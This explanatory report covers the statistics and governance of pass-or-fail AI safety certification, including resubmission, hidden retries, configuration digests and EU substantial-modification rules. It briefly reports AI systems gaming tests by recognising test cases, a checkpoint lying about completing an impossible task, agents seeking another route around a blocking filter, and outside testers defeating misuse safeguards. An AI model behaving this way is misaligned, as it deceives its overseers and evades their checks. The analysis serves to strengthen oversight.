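# Pass-or-fail safety certification of AI systems: resubmission, disclosure and configuration shopping

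## How a pass-or-fail safety assessment works

A pass-or-fail safety assessment is a test that an AI system must pass before its developer can put it into service or advertise it as safe for some purpose. Aircraft and medicines go through similar approvals, but AI systems are much easier to alter than aircraft. A developer whose system fails can often change a prompt or add a safeguard and apply again soon afterwards. How much a pass shows about a system's safety depends partly on the earlier attempts and partly on how much a single attempt can show.

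### The parties and the steps

The developer is the company that submits the system. It knows the system best and has the most to gain from a pass. The assessor tests the system and gives the verdict. A relying party is anyone who acts on the verdict, such as a regulator, a customer, an insurer setting a premium or a court. Relying parties usually see the verdict but little of the testing behind it.

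deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, describes the procedure in enough detail to calculate with. The developer first freezes a configuration, meaning everything that fixes how the system behaves, such as the model version, prompts, tools and safeguards. A pass covers that configuration alone. The developer also declares the mix of situations that the system will meet in use, and the assessor draws test cases at random from that mix.

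The assessor then runs the cases and counts the failures, which takes some judgment. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which describes a method for testing AI agents inside companies, uses the example of an agent that approves customers' product reviews for publication. If the agent publishes a review containing somebody's email address, it has plainly failed. But sometimes the grader, which may itself be a language model, cannot reach a conclusion. Song counts such a case as a failure under safety rules and drops it from the total under quality rules. That choice could decide the verdict for a system near the limit.

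Finally, the assessor compares a cautious upper estimate of the system's true failure rate with a threshold, the limit on how often an acceptable system may fail. The system passes if the estimate is below the threshold. The assessor uses this estimate rather than the observed failure rate because a bad system can do well on a test by chance. An attempt is one submission of one configuration to one assessor, and a resubmission is a further attempt after a failed one.

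A pass-or-fail verdict gives less information than a score. In the example below, systems with 3 and 11 failures both pass, while a system with 12 fails. A score shows those differences and leaves the decision to the reader. deVadoss objects that scores describe a model under one test protocol, whereas legal duties apply to a deployment, with its particular tools and users.

An audit of a company examines its safety protocols. NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, distinguishes this kind of evaluation from evaluations that probe AI systems. An auditor can conclude that a company monitors its models carefully without having measured any model's failure rate, and a configuration can pass its test even if the company's controls are poor.

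### Eleven failures in 400 trials

In deVadoss's main example, the assessor runs 400 trials with a failure rate threshold of 5%. The assessor accepts at most a 2.5% chance of passing a system whose true failure rate is 5% or more. A system therefore passes if it fails no more than 11 trials, or 2.75%, which is a little over half the threshold.

The gap is there because of luck. A system that truly fails 5% of the time will fail 20 times in 400 trials on average, but the count varies from one set of trials to the next. If the assessor passed every system with fewer than 20 failures, a 5% system would get through nearly half the time. To find a safer cut-off, the assessor uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when every trial fails independently with the same probability. For a system exactly at the threshold,

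P(at most k failures) = the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(400, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(400 − i)

where C(400, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 400 trials fail. With k = 11 the sum is 1.9%. With k = 12 it is 3.6%, which is over the permitted 2.5%. So the cut-off is 11. Failures come in whole numbers, and no cut-off gives exactly 2.5%; the assessor has to settle for the stricter 1.9%. Checking the 5% case is enough, since systems that fail more often than that are even less likely to pass.

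Statisticians often state the same rule as an upper bound on the failure rate, using a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After k failures, the assessor finds the true failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and treats that rate as the highest still plausible. The bound is just under 5% after 11 failures and just over 5% after 12. The method is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a bell-curve approximation.

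The same formula shows how systems of different quality would fare:

| True failure rate | Average failures in 400 trials | Chance of a pass | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 89.0% | Pass |
| 5% | 20 | 1.9% | Fail |
| 6% | 24 | 0.20% | Fail |
| 8% | 32 | about 0.001% | Fail |

A false pass is a pass for a system whose true failure rate is at or above the threshold, and a false fail is a fail for a system whose true rate is below it. The rule caps the chance of a false pass but not of a false fail. A system that fails 2% of the time, well below the threshold, still gets a false fail in 11% of attempts.

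Acceptable systems are much less likely to pass when their failure rates are closer to the threshold. deVadoss calculates that a system with an average failure rate of 3.3% passes only 33% of the time. Quadrupling the number of trials to 1,600 raises that to 91%. But at 4.6%, which is still acceptable, the larger test raises the chance of passing only from 4.2% to 9.0%. The test is designed primarily to protect the relying party, which leaves developers with more failed attempts or bigger tests. The best reason to allow resubmission is that a developer with an acceptable 3.3% system will probably fail the smaller test.

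The 1.9% is the chance that a system at the threshold passes, but a relying party usually wants to know how likely it is that a system with a pass is unacceptable. That depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose half of all applicants fail 2% of trials and half fail 5%. About 2% of the passes will then be false. If 95 applicants in 100 fail 5% of trials and only five fail 2%, about 29% of the passes will be false, under the same rule and with the same 400 trials.

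All these figures assume that the trials resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way under test as it does elsewhere. In one of deVadoss's calculations, a system with a true failure rate of 6% recognises every test case and fails 60% less often under test, which raises its chance of passing from 0.2% to 74.3%. The threshold also applies to the average failure rate, so a system that fails 2% of the time for most people and 15% of the time for a group making up 1% of its use would have an 84.9% chance of passing the 400-trial test. deVadoss derived these results from formulas and simulations and tested no real AI system. The binomial arithmetic doesn't need experimental support, but experiments are needed to show whether real systems satisfy its assumptions, and deVadoss leaves that to a later study.

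### Success on every run

Song proposes a simpler, stricter rule for the most serious failures. The same language model can give different answers to the same input, even at its least random setting, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests, so one successful run proves little. Song adopts the pass^k measure from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to users. The tester runs each case k times, and the case passes only if all k runs succeed. (Pass@k credits a case if any run succeeds, so it measures capability rather than reliability.) Song uses three to five runs and requires a 100% pass^k rate for safety rules, reasoning that one forbidden action in five runs is still a breach.

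Under this rule, a system tested on 20 cases with five runs each must succeed in all 100 runs to pass. If every run fails independently with the same probability, a system that fails 5% of the time passes in 0.6% of attempts, so the rule is stricter than deVadoss's 400-trial rule. It is also much harder on good systems. A system that fails 2% of the time passes in only 13% of attempts, compared with 89% under the 400-trial rule.

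However, the independence of these runs is doubtful. An agent might handle nearly every review correctly but always mishandle one particular kind. Running each case five times would then add no evidence, and the 100 runs would be worth only as much as 20. An agent that reliably mishandles 5% of cases would pass with a probability of 36%. Depending on how failures cluster, the same rule therefore passes a system with a 5% failure rate between 0.6% and 36% of the time, and Song sets no limit on false passes by which to judge whether that is acceptable. Adding new cases, rather than repeating the same ones, would help.

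If an assessor sets a 5% failure-rate threshold and permits a 2.5% chance of a false pass, the shortest test that can produce a pass has 72 independent trials and allows no failures. It needs less than a fifth as much testing as deVadoss's. But a system with a 2% failure rate would pass only 23% of the time, so most of the reduction in testing comes from failing more acceptable systems.

Song mainly adds a view about which failures should be counted together. For simplicity, deVadoss gives every failure equal weight, so three of the 11 failures permitted under the 400-trial rule could be leaks of personal data. Song constructs an example in which a prompt edit raises an agent's overall success rate from 91.0% to 93.5% but causes it to approve reviews containing personal data in 3 cases out of 20. A rule based on the total would favour the edit, while a separate zero-tolerance rule for personal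 data would block it. Song invented the numbers to show how this can happen and does not claim to have measured how often it does.

### A limit fixed by public authority

Neither rule specifies where the threshold should come from. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes setting it a separate first stage, in which a public authority fixes the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions the system must cope with. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, since engineering alone cannot decide how much harm to tolerate. In the second stage, a statistical tool uses the system's outputs, without access to its internal workings, to compute an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

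One worked example is automatic emergency braking, in which a neural network has to recognise pedestrians on camera. The limit, borrowed from aviation, is one failure in a billion operating hours. The regulator and developer divide it among three causes of failure (glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise), each weighted by how often cars encounter it. The tester collects images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, distorts each one at random many times, and records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If those confidence scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tester can calculate the probability that the network will choose the wrong answer. The tester averages these probabilities over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error, using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how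 far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one.

Levy and Perl present this as a proof of concept, with no measured data, and it seems unworkable at the stated limit, because getting Hoeffding's margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence takes about 2.3 billion billion images. Even in deVadoss's much easier setting, with 400 trials and the same 2.5% error allowance, the margin is 6.8 percentage points, so a system with no failures would miss the 5% threshold. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. The units also don't match, since aviation's limit is per hour and the test measures failures per distorted image.

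Levy and Perl report that the bell-curve assumption often fails for language models when the distortions are typing errors, and without it the formal guarantee does not hold. The separation of roles is the more useful part of the proposal, because when an authority publishes its limit in advance, the developer cannot pick one that its system happens to meet.

### Why the verdict has only two values

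Safety assessments give a pass-or-fail result partly because the companies that rely on them often face a yes-or-no decision. An app store lists a product or refuses it, and an insurer offers cover or declines. deVadoss wants such companies to demand proof of a pass as a condition of service. But an app store could apply its own cutoff to a published failure rate, so the need for a yes-or-no decision does not explain why so many assessments publish nothing more detailed.

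*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) offers an explanation based on sellers' incentives. In its economic model, a seller who does not yet know the quality of what is for sale privately chooses a test. The test may produce a result that the seller can prove to buyers, or it may produce nothing usable. The seller then either shows the result or claims to have none. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if they see a result, so they cannot tell a seller who hides a bad result from one whose test produced nothing. They take this into account when deciding how much to pay a seller who shows no result.

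Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and a test reveals the exact quality four times in five and otherwise gives no result. Sellers who stay silent are then a mixture of those who got no result, whose average quality is 50, and those hiding poor results. Buyers pay silent sellers about 31, and every seller with a provable result above 31 shows it. Now suppose a certificate stating only that quality is above 31 replaces the full test. The same sellers stay silent and still receive 31. Sellers who pass all receive about 65, their average quality, and a seller who has not yet taken the test can expect 50 on average, as with the full test. Finer grades among the passes would not raise this average. If the simple certificate is cheaper, or more likely to yield a provable result, sellers will choose it, which is why DeMarzo and colleagues expect pass-or-fail tests to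 dominate wherever sellers choose the test.

Sellers who choose their own test also choose a standard that is too low. Suppose buyers expect a test with a standard of 57. They would then pay about 35 to a seller who shows no result, because more sellers of middling quality would be in that group. A seller could secretly take the easier test, show the result if it passed, and otherwise still receive 35 because buyers would believe the test was hard. This temptation disappears only when sellers use the test that minimizes what buyers pay when shown no result, which has a standard of 31.

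At that standard, a product of quality 35 sells for the same 65 as a product of quality 95, although 35 is far nearer to the price of a product with no disclosed result. A higher standard that failed such products would bring prices closer to true quality. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the most informative standard lies halfway between the price of a product with a disclosed pass and the price of one with no disclosed result, and is always higher than the standard sellers choose. In this example it is 57. They also show that when tests cost money, a suitably higher minimum standard can cut total spending on tests, because fewer sellers take one. A certifier with a monopoly sets a higher standard than sellers would, but fewer sellers take its test because it charges for it.

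This result is theoretical, without data, and AI developers do not fit the model exactly because they test their own systems first and so know more than their customers. DeMarzo and colleagues also consider that case and find that sellers with good private news choose harder tests to set themselves apart, while the rest behave as before. They call a standard "better" if it makes prices more accurate. The model leaves out people who never buy the product but may still be hurt by it, so a regulator would have to weigh them separately. The argument still gives reason to expect easy pass-or-fail tests where developers can choose the test and keep quiet about a fail.

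### Who tests frontier systems in late 2026

The United States does not yet have anything resembling this kind of certification for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified benchmark of hacking ability and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models cross its threshold. Developers may choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Crossing the threshold marks a model as powerful but does not establish whether it is safe. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the same official sets the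 standard and applies it. On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord has no penalties and does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI has already signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks include looking for covert misbehaviour and for gaps in the company's own tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety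 agreement with four firms*. The evaluators will publish their findings, but these will not result in a pass or fail, and schemes for licensed private assessors are still proposals. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, whereas an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators.

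## What counts as the configuration that passed

A pass applies to one frozen configuration, but people usually refer to a system by its model's name, which can cover several configurations. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, running at a setting that uses more computing power on each answer. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats safety test results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about Pro, though it tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could affect the risks. OpenAI also gives verified security professionals access with looser limits on help with hacking. If an assessor announced that "GPT-5.5" had passed a test, a relying party would not know which of these configurations the assessor had tested.

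### The parts of a configuration

Besides the model version, prompts, tools and safeguards, a configuration includes the system's memory and resource limits, as deVadoss notes. Applied to the agent that approves customers' product reviews, the parts might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The dated release of the language model, as well as its product name |
| Prompts | Standing instructions on which reviews to publish |
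| Tools and permissions | Access to the review database and the power to publish |
| Memory | Notes the agent keeps from earlier reviews |
| Resource limits | How long the agent may reason about each review |
| Safeguards | A filter that looks for email addresses before publication |
| Hosting | The servers and software that run the model |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the AI benchmark developer MLCommons, proposes a similar list for agents in banks. It adds the agent's credentials, the person accountable for it and when the configuration was in force. An agent with read-only access to a test environment carries different risks from the same product with access to live systems. If several agents work together, the draft would also record which of them can delegate tasks or pass credentials to the others.

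The developer's declared conditions of use are a separate part of the claim, because the same configuration can be used on easy or difficult cases.

### Eight configurations with similar accuracy

Prompts are probably the easiest part of a configuration to change, and an overall score can hide the effect of changing them. In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of AI assurance in public services, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's older model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister from 1997 to 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions. Yorke compared eight configurations. The default gave the model full descriptions of the topics and six worked examples. Others left out the examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, named the historical period or changed the format of the answer.

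Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the configurations did not all give the same label for 24.3% of the questions. To measure how much labels vary when nothing is changed, Yorke ran the default five more times. Even at the setting that should make answers least random, pairs of these runs differed on 2.78% of labels on average, and 5.42% of questions changed label at least once. Each of the other seven configurations differed from the original default run on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels.

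If an assessor had required 69% accuracy, the default would have passed with 69.6% and the step-by-step version would have failed with 68.5%, although the difference could easily be due to chance. With a pass mark of 65%, all eight versions would have passed, even though their results differed on a quarter of the questions. In a safety test, a new prompt could leave the failure rate unchanged while changing which people the failures affect.

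Yorke also simulated a safeguard that sends uncertain answers to a human reviewer, flagging any answer where the model's highest probability for any topic was below 0.99. Depending on the configuration, it flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers to the 1,200 questions. It worked fairly well for the default, where it flagged 36.0% of answers and the rest were 83.6% accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, it flagged 0.9% and the rest were 68.7% accurate, almost the same as without review.

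Some of that gap may come from how Yorke extracted the probabilities. When a model reasons before it answers, the procedure can take a probability from before the final answer. The result is therefore poor evidence of the model's confidence. It still matters for certification, because the procedure that decides which answers reach a reviewer is a safeguard, and it stopped working properly when the prompt changed.

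The experiment covered one model and one task, and it measured disagreements about topics rather than safety failures. Yorke ran the repeats in September 2026, five months after the main experiment, using a model name that doesn't specify a version, so some of the disagreement with the default, beyond the 2.78%, could come from changes over time. This doesn't affect the 24.3%, because all eight configurations ran in April.

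### New tools, stricter filters, model updates and longer thinking

Adding tools can make it harder for an agent to choose the right one. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) proposes a certificate of how reliably an agent chooses from a fixed set of tools, which is valid only for that set. When the researchers expanded the set from 300 to 1,300 with harmless additions, the certified figure fell from 0.19 to 0.17 in one test condition and from 0.22 to 0.19 in another. This gradual decline suggests that a harmless new tool need not make an old result worthless. But if a new tool lets the review agent issue refunds, the old result doesn't show how well it handles them, because the original test would not have included any refunds.

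A system needs retesting even if the only change is a stricter output filter, as *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains. If the filter ends the task when the agent attempts something risky, the agent can do no further harm, although the task remains unfinished. But if the filter refuses the action and lets the agent try again, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Records from before the change don't contain these second attempts. Zhao and colleagues tested two filters of this kind on an agent issuing commands on an isolated computer, and found that 7,200 recorded runs were not enough to decide whether to approve either one. They then restarted only the runs that each filter would have blocked, from saved states, and reached the same decisions as in live tests, using half as many calls to the agent. A developer with suitable records may therefore be able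 to retest a filter with fewer calls than full live tests require.

Many developers build on another company's model, which the supplier can update without their involvement. OpenAI, for example, takes the comparison figures for its older models from their latest versions, and warns that these figures may differ slightly from the ones it published at launch. A developer may therefore be running a different system even if its own prompts and tools haven't changed.

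Even a narrow update can change a system's behaviour well outside its subject. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) updated language models on subjects such as medicine and law, then tested each on 3,000 questions outside the subject of its update. Between 9.1% and 35.2% of the written answers changed, partly because some updated models no longer stated an answer within the short space allowed. Safety behaviour changed much less. The medical update changed 1.4–2.1% of decisions about whether to refuse 720 unsafe requests, compared with a background level of 0.3–1.0%. Still, if 2% of a system's decisions changed from safe to unsafe, its failure rate could rise from 3.3% to 5.3%, exceeding the 5% that deVadoss's threshold accepts.

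How a higher limit on thinking time affects a result depends on what the assessment measures. More thinking could reduce careless mistakes, but it could also enable a model to complete a dangerous task that it failed under the old limit. A higher limit is therefore especially likely to invalidate a pass that rests on a model's inability to do something, so OpenAI's separate tests of GPT-5.5 Pro are a sensible precaution.

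### Gaps between tested and released versions

In December 2024, OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1. Safety tests in its system card had used a different version from the one customers received. An OpenAI engineer explained that fast progress meant writing more system cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous rather than to show exactly what they could do. That defence is reasonable for a model far from any danger threshold, since a small change is unlikely to alter the verdict, but it is much weaker for a model close to the threshold.

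Outside testers often receive early versions as well. miclchen collected examples from developers' published documents in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and checking some of the entries. In 2025, METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a copy saved before the model was finished. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before the model's launch in September 2025. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026, two weeks before OpenAI published the system card.

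The GPT-5.5 card describes a more serious gap. The UK institute tested the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking and, in six hours of expert work, developed a single method that defeated them on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented the institute from checking whether the final ones worked. OpenAI reports that its final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity attacks from separate tests by other outside experts. That shows the company had dealt with those attacks, but not whether another six hours of work would have produced a new one.

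Apollo Research tested what OpenAI calls a "representative checkpoint" of GPT-5.5. The checkpoint lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The released model's rate could be higher or lower. The tested and released versions may differ simply because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, while outside testing takes days or weeks. A developer might also choose an unrepresentative version to get a better score, as Meta did with Llama 4 on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, but there is no sign that OpenAI did so. If a pass is meant to cover the released configuration, the developer has to stop changing the model earlier or the assessor has to repeat some tests at the end.

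### Fixing a configuration's identity

To make substitutions easier to detect, deVadoss would give each configuration a digest, a short string of characters calculated from a file or set of files. Changing a single letter produces a completely different digest, and finding two different files with the same digest is practically impossible. The assessor records the digest with the verdict, and anybody with access to the running configuration can recalculate it and compare the two.

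*Anumati* (2026) proposes a system for recording which policies an agent has accepted. The system calculates one digest from the model's identifier, tools, system prompt and reasoning settings. A relying party can require a new evaluation after any change, or only when the version number changes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a run-time check that gives an agent access only while the digest of its current tools matches the one in its certificate. deVadoss wants the platform hosting the system to run such checks, since a developer could benefit from overlooking a mismatch.

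*Attestable Audit* (2026) links a system's digest to an audit's verdict and compares the digest with the software that is running. The method depends on trusted hardware and its built-in software. If either turns out to have a security flaw, the certificate stops being valid, and someone has to rerun the audit on a repaired machine even if the AI system is unchanged.

A digest covers only what its designers include. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the developer can usually record its name but not its contents, so a silent update leaves the digest unchanged. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, the digest of a closed-source tool covers only its name, version and interface, so a silent update to the tool would also leave it unchanged. Zhao and colleagues point out that the way a server groups requests can also change a model's outputs, and few people would think to include that in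 a configuration.

Memory is particularly hard to handle. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* leaves out memories and preferences, so an agent could pick up a bad habit from earlier tasks and keep its certificate. deVadoss includes memory, but an agent that makes notes every day then has a new digest every day. An assessor could instead fix the memory's initial contents and the rules for adding to them, then test the agent with a realistic set of accumulated notes.

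Sometimes an outsider cannot calculate a digest. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a prototype auditing tool built as a custom version of ChatGPT, and reports that the platform offered no complete export of its configuration. The tool marks the unavailable settings as "not externally verifiable" and lists the evidence needed to confirm them. This is less satisfying than a digest, but better than certifying a configuration that no outsider can inspect.

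A system can also get worse because something outside it changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses those ratings to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The supplier recalibrates the rating system to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings no longer mean what they did when the alarm system was tested, so the alarm system may perform worse even though its digest still matches. deVadoss acknowledges that a run-time check detects only mismatches in what the developer declared.

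Trivial changes also alter the digest. Correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt changes it as completely as removing a safety filter does. The digest shows only that something has changed, so the certification scheme needs a separate rule for deciding whether the pass still applies.

### When a change voids a pass

Under the EU AI Act, developers must show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, a process known as conformity assessment. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market, that the developer did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. If a system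 keeps learning after release, changes in its performance do not count as long as the developer specified them in advance and documented them.

The definition does not cover changes between testing and release, such as those to o1, because it applies only once the system is on the market. It can also be hard to apply, since the developer may have to test the changed system to find out whether the change affects compliance and so requires another assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, uses the broader phrase "may affect" and gives a change of operating system as an example. On that reading, reasonable doubt about whether a change affects compliance would be enough to require a new assessment.

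CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, lists changes that could affect compliance, including added tools, retrained models, reconfigured filters, and prompts that unlock new capabilities. None of these changes automatically counts as substantial. If a supplier replaces the model inside a hiring tool, whether the change is substantial depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated it. This gives developers a reason to describe their future changes broadly. A plan that covers "model upgrades" without setting limits on performance would give relying parties little protection. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

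These rules do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. The European Union amended the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) after delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for assessment. For systems used in areas such as hiring and education, the deadline has moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. As Yorke notes, the Act lets developers of many of these systems assess their own compliance, so a new assessment will often involve no outside tester.

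deVadoss proposes a much stricter rule, under which any change to the configuration is a substantial modification. deVadoss presents this as a way to put the Act's term into practice, but it goes further than the Act, which exempts planned changes and those that affect neither compliance nor purpose. The advantage of the strict rule is that nobody has to judge whether a change matters, and a relying party can check compliance by comparing digests.

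Under the strict rule, a developer that updated its system every week would need 20,800 trials a year using deVadoss's 400-trial test. Even if the system's true failure rate stayed at 2%, it would get about six false fails a year, because each test has an 11% chance of producing one. Unless the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the developer can keep the service running after a failed update by using the previous configuration, which still has its pass. The strict rule would also delay urgent repairs, like the update OpenAI made after the UK institute defeated its safeguards. Developers would probably respond by making fewer and larger updates.

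The EU rule costs less, but small changes can add up. If each weekly update raised a system's failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate would go from 2% to 5% in 30 weeks, and a 400-trial test would be unlikely to detect any single increase. The Act compares the changed system with the one originally assessed, so the total change should count. But somebody has to measure the total, and a developer who looks only at the latest update could miss it.

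Hsu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each certificate has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it or require a partial retest. Other changes would have no effect. Expanding an agent's permissions, removing an important control, or changing the model in a way that could alter the tested behaviour would normally void the certificate. The proposal is still a draft. It could be expensive for large companies, because a material change to a shared platform would void the certificate of every agent that relies on it. The bank BNY, for example, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform.

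Partial retests could reduce these costs. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* suggests quickly checking how much an update changes the agent's shortlists of tools, and fully recertifying only if the change is large. EU guidance on product rules similarly lets a developer skip tests of anything a modification has not affected. Partial retesting makes sense for a new tool or filter whose effects are easy to trace. It is harder to justify for an update to the model itself, because many answers outside the update's intended subject also changed in *Where Did the Update Go?*.

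For systems updated weekly, the compromise looks better than either alternative if the assessor writes the list of changes before the developer makes them. The digest would reveal each declared change, and the list would determine how much retesting it needs. Changes to the model would normally require a full retest, so the developer would have good reason to change the model less often than the prompts or tools. The expiry date would limit how long an undetected change could continue under an old pass.

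## What a pass shows after several attempts

A developer may have submitted the same configuration several times before it passed. Resubmission gives another chance to acceptable systems that failed through bad luck, but also to unacceptable ones.

One argument against unlimited resubmission rests on four premises: attempts take the developer little money or effort, each attempt gives an unsafe system some chance of passing, relying parties see the pass but not the earlier failures, and the developer's changes between attempts do not make the system safer. If all four hold, a persistent developer can get a pass for almost any system, so relying parties learn nothing from a pass. How far the premises hold varies considerably between assessments.

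### Secret retries of an unchanged system

Call a system safe if its true failure rate is below the threshold, and unsafe otherwise. Suppose that safe systems pass 90% of the time, unsafe systems pass 5% of the time, and half of the systems that developers submit are safe. (These are round numbers for illustration.) Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system with a pass is safe:

P(safe | pass) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 94.7%

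Now suppose the developer may submit the same system up to n times and mention only the pass. A system that passes each attempt with probability p will pass at least once unless it fails every time, so its overall chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Putting that in place of the 0.90 and the 0.05 gives these results:

| Attempts allowed | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is safe |
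|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 23% | 82% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% | 61% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 52% |

With no limit at all, the last column falls to 50%, which was the chance before anyone tested anything.

The same formula also appears in other settings where people can retake a test. *Group Acceptance Sampling Plan for Re-Submitted Lots Under Generalized Pareto Distribution* (Mughal, Zain and Aziz, 2015) uses it for factory inspection, where a producer may dispute a batch's rejection, draw a second sample and discard the first. *Retake Opportunities, Pass Probabilities, and Preparation for Exams* (Bertola, 2024) applies it to university exams, and compares retakes to dismissing a positive COVID test and testing again until the result is negative. The last column has a counterpart in science, where several teams may test the same claim and a single positive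 result gets the attention. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) derives a formula for the chance that such a claim is true, and it gives the same percentages for these numbers.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the assessor reused the same test cases, an unchanged system would tend to fail on the same ones again, and retrying would help less. But a developer who has seen the cases can prepare for them. *When another assessment attempt is bad for progress*, a review of university resits, makes this point about exams that draw on a bank of old questions.

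### When the number of attempts is public

The number of attempts is in itself strong evidence of whether a system is safe. In the example that allows up to 20 attempts, a safe system makes 1.1 on average and an unsafe one makes about 13.

A safe system is 18 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass an attempt (90% against 5%), and an unsafe system is 9.5 times as likely as a safe one to fail (95% against 10%). If the odds that a system is safe are even before testing, a pass on the first attempt raises them to 18 to 1. If the unchanged system fails once and then passes, the odds are 18/9.5, or about 1.9 to 1, which is a 65% chance that it is safe. If it fails twice and then passes, they are 18/9.5², or about 0.2 to 1, which is a 17% chance. A relying party who assumed a 50% chance before the tests should now consider the system less likely to be safe, even though it passed.

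To make up for two failures, the unchanged system would need three passes in a row. Two would raise the chance that it is safe to 78%, and a third to 98%. McManus and Ludka (2012), in *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, similarly argue that the pass mark in doctors' exams should rise with each attempt. They suggest that it could perhaps also depend on the candidate's earlier marks, so that someone who failed badly has to do better than someone who just missed. They admit that this would be hard to put into practice.

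Another way to use the earlier results is to add them up. Mughal and colleagues distinguish resubmission, which discards the first sample, from two-stage sampling, which combines it with the second. Suppose an unchanged system takes deVadoss's 400-trial test three times and fails 20 trials, then 18, then 11. The last result would pass on its own. But the total is 49 failures in 1,200 trials, and a single test of that size, with the same 2.5% allowance for false passes, would accept only about 45. Pooling keeps the earlier failures in the count after a lucky batch, but it doesn't completely solve the problem, because the developer can still stop as soon as the running total looks good.

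These corrections work only if the attempt record is complete. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out an audit method for AI research agents, requires every started attempt to stay in the record, including timeouts, invalid outputs and infrastructure failures. Without that rule, a developer could cancel an attempt that was going badly and call it a crash. Inconclusive results must stay in the record too. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, returns "inconclusive" when there is too little evidence to decide, for example when an agent that must succeed 85% of the time succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. Its limit on false passes applies to a single test, so a developer who quietly reran every inconclusive test until one passed would exceed the limit without recording a failure.

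Even if nobody can see the attempts, the assessor can allow for them by setting a stricter standard. In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, McCloskey and Michaillat (2020) calculate how strict a scientific test should be if researchers respond to the rewards for positive results. Using evidence from the social and medical sciences, they conclude that the permitted chance of a false positive should be about a fifth of its nominal value. In the 400-trial test, that would cut the permitted chance from 2.5% to 0.5% and the permitted failures from 11 to nine. A system with a 2% failure rate would then pass 72% of the time instead of 89%. However, the one-fifth figure reflects how researchers behave, and developers with automated tests may be able to retry far more often.

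### How easily an unsafe system passes

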